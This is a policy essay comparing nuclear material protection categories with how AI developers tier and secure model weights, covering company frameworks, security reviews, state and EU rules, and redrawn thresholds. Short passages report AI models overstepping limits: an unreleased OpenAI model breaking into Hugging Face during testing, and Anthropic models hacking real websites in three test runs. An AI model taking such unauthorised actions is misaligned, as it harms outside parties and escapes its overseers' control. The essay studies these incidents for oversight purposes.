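According to company filings quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this.

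METR, an outside reviewer, had already calculated from an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, close to the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic did not publish some of its forecasts, so readers cannot check the November decision.

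Crossing this threshold had little automatic effect on how weights are protected. Anthropic advises the industry to adopt roughly SL4 at this tier, while the *Financial Times* had reported earlier in the year that the company itself was at or just below SL3. Anthropic's own plan requires research into better security rather than a particular level, and the company had already launched those research projects by April. The nuclear equivalent would be moving material into a higher category and requiring its operator to work on better protection, without setting a level to reach.

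Later that month, Anthropic did postpone the release of a new model by six weeks and limit staff use of it, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company might extend the delay in January. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes it as a delay to training. Anthropic also planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones.

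The delay is evidence that a company can stop without a binding commitment. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic said it delayed because its filters against misuse were not good enough and the model might take unauthorised actions such as hacking. However, neither reason concerns theft, and a thief with the weights could run the model without the filters.

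### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A graded scheme would normally strengthen the protection of the weights at the same time, because anyone who stole them would gain the ability that made general release too dangerous.

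Anthropic's policy did not require the company to strengthen the security of Mythos Preview in response to the model's hacking ability. Version 3.4 of the policy has no cyber threshold, and the list of changes since the February rewrite does not mention removing one, so there was presumably none in April either. The required protection would have stayed at ASL-3, which the company already applied to its leading models because of the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic may have strengthened the model's security voluntarily.

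Restricting access to a model helps prevent misuse by customers, while securing its weights helps prevent theft. Restricting access can also make theft more attractive. When anyone can pay to use a model, a criminal may find it easier to open an account and try to get round the safeguards than to steal the weights. Theft becomes one of the few ways to get the model's capabilities when only a few organisations can use it.

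By contrast, OpenAI's framework has a cyber threshold, so Astra's hacking ability led to stronger protection of the weights. Two days after confirming the Critical rating, OpenAI released the model broadly with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted those tools to a smaller group.

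OpenAI's rule also depends on the company noticing the capability in time. Before Astra's release, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires the monitoring during reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as its Sol model, which takes about 20% more compute.

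## Who assigns the tier and who checks the protection

OpenAI misjudged how capable its unreleased model was, and nobody outside the company could correct the mistake. When a company holds plutonium, a state regulator sets the material's category, approves the protection and then tests it. AI developers still do most of this themselves, although governments have begun to do some of it.

### Licences, inspections and mock attacks

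In the United States, a private company needs a licence from the NRC to hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium. An applicant for a Category I quantity must submit a security plan, which the NRC has to approve before the material arrives. The company may later strengthen the plan without the NRC's permission, but may not make it less effective without it. Resident inspectors work at both of the civilian Category I sites.

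The NRC also tests the guards. Since 2005, federal law has required it to evaluate security at sensitive sites at least once every three years, using force-on-force exercises like those at Livermore. A company that does badly has to make up for the weakness at once, for instance by posting extra guards.

Passing a single exercise is weak evidence that the protection works. Guards who would lose to one real attack in five still have an 80% chance of passing one test and a 51% chance of passing three in a row. Three tests take six years at the legal minimum frequency.

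The people who run the tests need supervision too. In January 2004, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, who worked for the security company Wackenhut, had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks before an exercise. Later that year, the nuclear power industry chose Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for civilian power plants, about half of which Wackenhut guarded. The 2005 law told the NRC to reduce such conflicts of interest.

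Anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium or uranium-235 must tell the NRC within one hour of discovering a theft or loss. The NRC can fine a company or change, suspend or revoke its licence. A company that loses its licence cannot legally keep the material, so licensees have good reason to comply with lesser demands.

Mitch and colleagues compared security rules in several American industries and found that the federal government tends to take charge where a failure would endanger the public or national security. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would endanger both.

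Parts of the nuclear system are closer to self-regulation. The Department of Energy owns the weapons laboratories, grades their material and inspects their guards, but its inspector general and the GAO examine that work and publish much of what they find. Internationally, no inspector can force a country to improve its physical protection. The IAEA's compulsory inspections are meant to detect governments diverting nuclear material, and the agency sends teams to review physical protection only when a country invites them.

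### Developers as their own regulators

For nuclear material, the NRC sets the required protection, *r(h)*, in regulations, confirms the hazard, *h*, by measurement, and tests the actual protection, *p*. Leading AI developers set the requirement, assess the hazard and check the protection themselves. A developer that falls short can improve its security, but it can also rewrite the requirement or decide that the model is less dangerous than it first appeared.

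thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way round it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the developer to act as if it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. His objection is that a commitment which bends to the company's judgement gives outsiders little to rely on, even when the judgement is sound.

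That judgement has become harder to make. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Who interprets the tests matters more when the results are inconclusive.

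Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the risk report. It had not done so when thezvi wrote, and he recommended that it request one next time. METR worked from an unredacted copy when it examined how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. But an outside reader of a company's report has much less access than an inspector who can enter the building and choose what to examine.

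### The December 2026 security reviews

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups but not skilled state hackers. Faisal says the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

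Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a real limitation because outsiders can hardly see many of the SL3 measures, such as internal approvals. RAND could have missed good or bad controls, so the true level might be higher or lower than it judged.

The main conclusion about Anthropic, however, does not depend on RAND. The company's August risk report described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that neither its own security nor any other leading developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Since SL3 covers insiders, Anthropic is probably a little below it by its own account. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker because it comes mainly from the newspaper's sources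 and Rosen.

None of this shows that Anthropic broke its own rules. ASL-3 also doesn't require protection against sophisticated insiders, so the company could be just below SL3 and still fully meet ASL-3. An inspector might find that Anthropic follows its own plan but falls short of what it advises the industry to do.

The rating also describes the companies rather than their models, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out. OpenAI said in August that it was strengthening protection of Astra's weights, but a company-wide rating cannot show whether it succeeded. A graded scheme would need a rating for each place that holds weights, much as a nuclear site can have stores in different categories.

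### Evidence from recent incidents

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. Breaking into a company is much easier than copying its weights, but three people with a commercial AI model are far weaker than the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. The incident therefore suggests that at least OpenAI's outer defences needed work.

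The failures Anthropic has disclosed concern access and monitoring. In April 2026, it reported errors in its security and other processes during the development of Claude Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant risks for that model, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

That same month, according to The Next Web, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The contractors used models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights. The incident is worrying for a graded scheme because Anthropic learned of it from a tip, and a spy copying weights would take care not to be noticed by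 anyone who might report it.

Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. According to thezvi, it carried out the review only after similar events at OpenAI. Anthropic says its checks of logged AI activity still did not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computer clusters, a gap that rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) singles out.

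Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about the three incidents in August. In a follow-up letter, Representative Greg Casar complained that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether it could affirm that there had been no other incidents. He also asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach. An NRC inspector with a similar question about a fuel plant could visit the plant and check.

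Most of this evidence is public because Anthropic published it. A company that disclosed less would look safer, so the incidents are a poor basis for ranking developers. They do show that a developer can be wrong about its own security for weeks at a time.

### What governments require so far

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 addresses the hazard a model poses. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) says the order creates a classified government assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities. The government will also work with companies to choose "trusted partners" who get early access to leading models. The approach is voluntary, and the assessment does not set the level of protection a developer must give a model that scores highly.

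Under the order, the measure of a model's hazard is secret. In nuclear practice, anyone can look up the category of 3 kg of plutonium, and the government keeps secret only the description of the attacker that the guards must defeat. There are good reasons for the order's secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model can attack would help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether two companies' models received the same treatment. One project in the Federation's programme proposes an independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

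The EU's code of practice comes closest to grading protection. A developer that signs it must set a security goal specifying which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the developer's models. The developer must adopt the security measures listed in the code or equally effective alternatives. In 2025, METR published a template for company frameworks that set the minimum at RAND's SL3.

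The EU sets a minimum level of protection for the most advanced models, and each developer chooses its own level above that. The code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must still provide adequate cybersecurity under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering, but sets no required level of security. A developer can break the law by failing to follow its own framework, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one.

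SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. By contrast, a US licensee that holds one gram or more of plutonium must report any loss or theft within an hour of discovering it. SB 53's narrow reporting requirement is probably the easiest weakness to fix.

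New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company does what it promised, but has no basis for saying the promise was too weak without an official scale.

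| Arrangement | Who judges the hazard | Who sets the protection | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC licence, Category I | The regulator, from the type and mass of material | The regulator, through its rules and the approved plan | Inspectors and mock attackers |
| Executive Order 14409 | The government, for cyber capability only | The developer | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Mainly the developer, once its model counts as high-risk | The developer, above a common floor | The developer and the AI Office |
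| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, in a published framework | The developer; the state can penalise violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer, in a published framework | Independent auditors, from 2028 |

The penalties also differ in size. Suppose that proper protection costs $50 million a year, as in the earlier example, and that a company which skimps has a one in five chance of being caught. A fine deters the company only if it is at least $250 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The EU's 3% would exceed $250 million for a company with a turnover above about $8.3 billion. Small fines still have some use because companies also worry about their reputation and about losing the model, but the state laws rely heavily on those other motives.

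### Proposals for an official scale

SAFE-AI, a law outlined by Mitch and colleagues, is the proposal closest to nuclear licensing. It would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the US Department of Commerce. A developer would register its models and assess itself. The institute would then assign the tier, approve the developer's security plan and inspect the site.

If a developer fell short, the institute could demand a plan to correct the problem, impose rising fines, publish the failure or suspend operations. Of these powers, suspension is the most like revoking a licence. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns about $27 million a day, so in the example above, a little over nine days of suspension would deter as much as the $250 million fine.

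The same researchers describe two milder schemes. In one, the government would buy AI only from developers that meet its security standards. In the other, an industry body would certify companies that volunteer. Both would burden developers less but probably achieve less security. The electricity industry's history supports that ranking. Its grid reliability standards were voluntary for years, and some utilities did not follow them fully. In 2005, Congress gave the industry's own standards body the power to punish violations.

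Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, would divide the checking between government and private firms. The government would set binding standards on a fixed cycle, examine developers itself, and accredit private verifiers. Developers could choose some of these verifiers, but in the final phase the government would assign one for each type of risk. Assigning verifiers matters because a verifier that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, as Wackenhut did when it tested its own guards. The government could also go to court to block a dangerous system, including one the developer uses only internally. ARI would limit the scheme to a few well-funded developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

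To prevent theft, it is important that the duties start before release, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory government vetting, with help from the intelligence agencies, before a model goes on sale. That could prevent misuse by customers, but not theft before launch. It also would not cover Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. Nuclear licensing avoids this problem because the licence covers possession, not sale.

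A regulator would also have to register weights rather than products. Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use, have the same weights but different filters. A scheme that graded the two products separately could put the same weights in two tiers.

Senator Maria Cantwell also put forward a framework in October 2026. In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed AI hazard levels modelled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Neither of those systems is quite suited to grading protection against theft. The Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities grade how far the harm from an accident could spread (beyond the site, across the site or only nearby), while the categories for physical protection grade how useful the material would be to a thief.

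Ranking materials by accident risk can give the opposite order from ranking them by theft risk. Fresh spent fuel would be very dangerous in an accident, but its radiation makes it hard to steal. Highly enriched uranium metal gives off little radiation and is one of the materials a thief would most want. Likewise, a model might be fairly safe behind its developer's filters and very dangerous in a thief's hands. Biosafety levels have a different drawback, since they grade containment rather than hazard. An official scale would have to keep accidents, theft and protection separate, or regulators could put the best security around the wrong models.

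### The case against a government scale

Some critics think an official scale would be premature. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI calls for federal institutions that can evaluate advanced systems and update their standards over time. Khan's critique for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the duties listed in the blueprint are really a sequence, in which evaluations and audits depend on steps that OpenAI does not spell out. Without agreed tests, this is a strong objection to grading hazard by law today. It applies less to checking protection, because inspectors can already check whether weights are on laptops or whether one employee can copy them alone.

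Standards also go out of date. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Some plants considered the guidance irrelevant. The authority for the programme then expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it. AI would probably make written standards obsolete much faster. A regulator could instead set a design basis threat and revise it each year, but would need people who understand the latest attacks.

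Inspectors qualified to do this work are scarce. The office that investigates breaches of American health records had 30% fewer investigators in 2023 than in 2010, even though breaches had risen sharply. Private checkers would only partly fill the gap. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates anyway. An AI regulator would also compete for staff with the companies it regulates. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes developers recruiting from the intelligence agencies, the obvious source of inspectors who know how states steal secrets.

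The government has threat intelligence that developers cannot easily buy. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, goes further and says the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The government could share intelligence without an official scale, but unless protection is required, a company could read the assessment and decide that the defence was too expensive.

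Of the objections to strict rules, cost affects companies most directly. Strict rules could keep small developers out of the market and slow large ones while competitors in China face no such delay. A narrow scope, like ARI's, would exempt most small companies. The effect on competition with China is harder to judge, because a developer also loses its lead if China steals its weights.

Mitch and colleagues cannot say how much security any of these arrangements would provide. They interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies, and too little data was public for them to tell which of the existing regimes protects best. They therefore relied on reasoned judgement rather than measurement when they ranked government enforcement above the alternatives.

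A regulator would also create risks. It would hold descriptions of every leading developer's defences, which would make it a valuable target for the same states. It could also misuse its power to suspend a company, for instance to punish one for criticising the government. ARI would let a judge promptly review emergency orders, and Third Way wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. These limits seem worth having, but a developer ordered to move its weights to a safer building could use the same court procedures to delay the move.

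## How material and models move between tiers

Regulators and developers have to revisit a tier after assigning it, because the material or model can become easier or harder to misuse and the thresholds can change. Nuclear material usually moves between categories slowly and predictably, but a model can become more dangerous within months, sometimes without any change to its weights.

### Blending, decay and disposal

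Operators can lower the category of highly enriched uranium by blending it down with natural or depleted uranium. For example, 10 kg of uranium at 93% enrichment contains 9.3 kg of uranium-235 and is in the IAEA's Category I. Adding 38.5 kg of natural uranium produces 48.5 kg at 19.75%. The blend contains slightly more uranium-235 than before, about 9.6 kg, but is in Category III because a thief would have to enrich it again. DOE's rules put it lower still, in Category IV.

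DOE's *Safeguards & Security Strategy*, an undated draft plan for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, describes a process in which the material would never move into a higher category. The site would store and process 455 casks of used fuel pebbles from two German reactors. Weapons-usable material makes up less than 0.5% of the weight in every cask, so all 455 together would be in Category IV. A fenced and lit storage pad with locks and regular patrols would be enough protection.

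Extracting the uranium would concentrate it, so the plan keeps its concentration below 25 g per litre in solutions and 10% by weight in solids, mostly by leaving it mixed with thorium. The plan also avoids making metal. This would keep the material at attractiveness level D, where no quantity counts as Category I.

The operator has to keep the concentration low throughout. Under DOE's table, 30 kg of uranium-235 in 1,250 litres of solution, or 24 g per litre, is in Category III. Evaporating 100 litres of water would raise the concentration to about 26 g per litre and move the same uranium into Category I.

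Spent fuel becomes easier to steal as its radiation fades. After roughly the first decade, most of the penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. If an assembly gives off 100 gray per hour at one metre, its dose rate would fall to 50 after 30 years and to 1 after about 200. The assembly would stay in its lower IAEA category for about 200 years, but would lose that lower category after 30 under the stricter limit that the NRC's staff proposed in 2015. Under either limit, the operator can calculate the date and build stronger protection in advance.

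DOE sites have more room for judgement. According to EFCOG's *Termination of Safeguards Controls Best Business Practices* (2014), a guide by the contractors who run these sites, material counts as highly irradiated if its radiation would probably make a thief fail. Each site decides this in its own risk assessment, so the answer could change if the site began to expect attackers willing to die.

A site can also remove waste from the scheme. DOE must first decide that it has no further use for the material, which normally has to be at level E. The concentration limit depends on how hard the material would be to extract. It is 0.1% by weight for solutions and oxides, and 1% for material sealed in glass or cement. A waste organisation then takes over and keeps the waste apart from material still under safeguards; EFCOG suggests that a roped-off area may be adequate. Officials can approve exceptions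 for more attractive material, and a site can return waste to its accounts if necessary. Old model weights can't be removed from protection in this way, because they remain usable until the developer deletes every copy.

### The dispute over uranium just under 20%

The 20% enrichment line is disputed because many new reactors would use fuel just below it. This fuel, high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), is between 10 and 20% uranium-235. In the journal *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued that the practical limit for weapons is nearer 12%. They estimated that several hundred to about 1,000 kg of uranium at 19.75% could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima.

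The US government was funding more than ten reactor designs whose cores would each contain from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). In the IAEA's table, about 51 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75% is enough for Category II, but no amount at that enrichment reaches Category I. Guards therefore have to detect a theft early but do not have to prevent it.

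Kemp and colleagues traced this gap to the small amounts of HALEU in use when officials wrote the rules. Most of it was in research reactors, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. An industry panel that influenced US policy also expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, a much better bomb material. The detailed reasons remain classified.

The researchers proposed capping the enrichment of power reactor fuel at 10 to 12%, or requiring Category I protection for large amounts of anything more enriched. They also wanted the US weapons laboratories to study the risk again and independent reviewers to check the work.

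The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion. It considered building a weapon from reactor fuel very difficult, and impossible with some types of fuel. It also objected to the United States changing an international limit by itself. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the argument unconvincing. They said anyone setting a limit should weigh the reduction in risk against the burden on nuclear technology, which they considered significant.

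The record of research reactors is weak evidence about power reactors that would hold far more HALEU. The Society's objection to acting alone is stronger on trade, because reactor fuel crosses borders and suppliers would need a common limit. But the treaty sets only minimum protection, so the United States could guard HALEU more strictly at home on its own.

US officials have mostly promised further study. In 2023 the NRC acknowledged that HALEU might need extra security measures. In January 2025 NNSA head Jill Hruby said the agency was "finalizing plans" for a National Academies report, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). Lyman has since taken up the idea of a Category I threshold for the fuel in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025). DOE's August 2026 order still kept any amount of uranium enriched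 to less than 20% in Category IV.

### How a model becomes more dangerous after classification

After classifying a model, a developer may train it further, connect it to better software tools or let it work for longer. For example, further training and repeated attempts at each problem raised DeepSeek-V3's score on a mathematics competition from about 16% to 87%. Further training produces new weights, which the developer can classify again. Better tools and more run-time compute make the existing weights more useful, including any copy already stolen.

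Developers mostly publish comparisons between new models and old ones, so there seems to be little public evidence of how much more capable the same weights become after classification. Anthropic partly measured this when it tested Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. In the standard version of a task on designing RNA sequences, a model had two hours and one million tokens. In a second version, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight scored reports on earlier attempts by a stronger model. An attacker who kept trying would have similar advantages.

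### When developers test again

In October 2024 Anthropic began to require a full reassessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of later improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the methods is a fourfold increase. Anthropic had found that the previous three-month limit pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It had also completed one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

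The 2026 policy relies instead on a risk report every three to six months, covering every publicly available model. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. New models prompt most of these extra analyses, so if users found a much better way to run an old model, Anthropic might not reassess it until the next regular report. METR found that nine of the twelve company policies it compared in 2025 included rules on when or how often to test.

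Anthropic can also classify a new model by comparing it with a stronger one. Opus 4.8 did worse than Claude Mythos Preview on most biological tests, and Anthropic had already judged Mythos Preview to be below the novel-weapons threshold. The company therefore gave Opus 4.8 only automated tests, without uplift trials or sessions with outside experts.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, objects that this reasoning works only if Opus 4.8 is no better than Mythos Preview at any relevant ability. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on one measure of RNA prediction and on part of a test on evading DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, but a mistake about Mythos Preview would carry over to every model classified by comparison with it.

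### Copies made before the tier rose

When a model moves up a tier, the developer has to find and protect every copy, including snapshots from different stages of training and any helpful-only version, which would be especially useful to a thief. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed interim measures if the full safeguards were not ready, and required the company to delete the weights if those measures were also inadequate. Version 3.4 of the policy has no such rule.

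Moving a model to stronger protection doesn't secure copies already stolen. Suppose a model spends two years under protection that leaves a 10% yearly chance of theft, then moves to protection that leaves a 1% chance. The chance that someone has stolen a copy by the end of the third year is 1 − 0.9² × 0.99, or 19.8%, nearly all of it from the first two years. Under the stronger protection from the start, the chance would be about 3%. A model's first tier should therefore allow for what people may later learn to do with it.

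### Lowering a tier when open models catch up

A model also becomes less worth stealing once anyone can download an equally capable one. In the earlier example, where theft would do $50 billion of harm, the developer should use the stronger protection if there is more than a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If an open model already makes 90% of that harm possible, theft adds only $5 billion, and that cutoff rises from 5% to 50%.

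Companies disagree about whether to take other companies' releases into account when grading a model. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the test is whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which it presumably would not do if an open model could give the same help. Google DeepMind measures expected harm against a world without generative AI, so other companies' releases do not change the result.

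Anthropic measures capabilities against a fixed baseline but lets competitors' models affect its decision to go ahead. In what it calls marginal risk analysis, it argues that its models add relatively little to the risk others already pose. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when the overall risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

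The main objection is that the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. Anthropic argued against pausing alone on similar grounds, saying that developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". But they would also set the pace if careful developers lowered their own protection to match. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments. A developer could even reduce the protection its next model needs by publishing the weights of a similar one.

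Unreleased models create a related problem. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi warns that a developer could hold back one model because it is too dangerous, then cite it as a reason to take fewer precautions with a weaker one. He does not think Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8, but he thinks the pattern is worth watching for.

I think lowering a model's tier is reasonable when a comparable open model exists, but much less so when the only comparable model is a rival's closed one. Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a rival's poorly protected weights may not have been stolen yet, and better security could prevent their theft. The assessment should also compare dangerous abilities directly. The US export rule of January 2025 used an average of common benchmarks, which could have exempted a model that was ordinary at most tasks but exceptionally good at biology.

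### Anthropic's redrawn thresholds

A developer can also move a model to a different tier by rewriting the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February 2026, and the company revised two of its thresholds over the next five months, the first in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| Threshold | Wording in February 2026 | Later wording | Anthropic's reason |
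|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | April: AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, plausibly because of automation. July: progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much | April: some readers might have thought the old wording meant doubling researchers' productivity. July: AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere |
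| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model could significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | May: a model could replace one of the few leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could complete the whole process. The damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19 | The new wording better reflects the threat that concerns the company |

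The July change can reverse a result. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by at most 10 points a year, and now improve by 12 but would improve by only 5 without AI's help. Progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, so it meets the April test, but it does not meet the July test because 12 is well short of 20, twice the earlier maximum.

Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement, in which faster progress leads to still faster progress. If AI only keeps progress steady, the existing trend may continue. The distinction is sensible, though steady progress could still produce dangerous models.

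The revisions came as the old tests were becoming harder to use. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its previous AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

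The change to the weapons threshold is more contentious. Anthropic's policy describes it as a revision, but the Opus 4.8 system card calls it a clarification and says the company's earlier arguments would hold under either wording. thezvi disagrees and calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to reach. He argues that a lack of leading specialists is only one of many obstacles to making a new weapon, that a well-funded state might succeed with less distinguished virologists, and that a model could be dangerous without helping with every step.

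He is probably right that fewer models would cross the new threshold, but "strictly" is too strong. The old wording required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so a model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet the new threshold but not the old one. Still, it is hard to call the change a "clarification" given Anthropic's later description of Claude Mythos 5. The company placed that model below the new threshold, but it would probably have met the old one. The new wording took effect on 26 May 2026, shortly before the model's release.

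### Two ways to revise a threshold

Anthropic can change a threshold quickly. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent is not required. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. Even so, thezvi, who reviews these documents regularly, learned of the May change only when he read the Opus 4.8 system card.

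The nuclear table is part of a treaty, so changing it would take the agreement of many governments. An operator with 2.1 kg of plutonium therefore can't raise the Category I threshold to 2.2 kg. But mistakes in the table are also hard to correct. The treaty's 2005 amendment came into force only in 2016, and if Kemp and colleagues are right about HALEU, the 20% enrichment threshold has been wrong for decades.

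Eleven years would be too long to wait for an amendment to an AI threshold, since the tests behind it can go out of date in months. thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they could never risk writing strict ones. But he wants developers to have much better reasons for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold, and to accept some real drawbacks from following a rule they have come to think is wrong. A developer could also judge each new model under both the old and the new wording for a year after any change. The Opus 4.8 system card prints the old and new weapons thresholds side by side, but assesses the model only under the new one.
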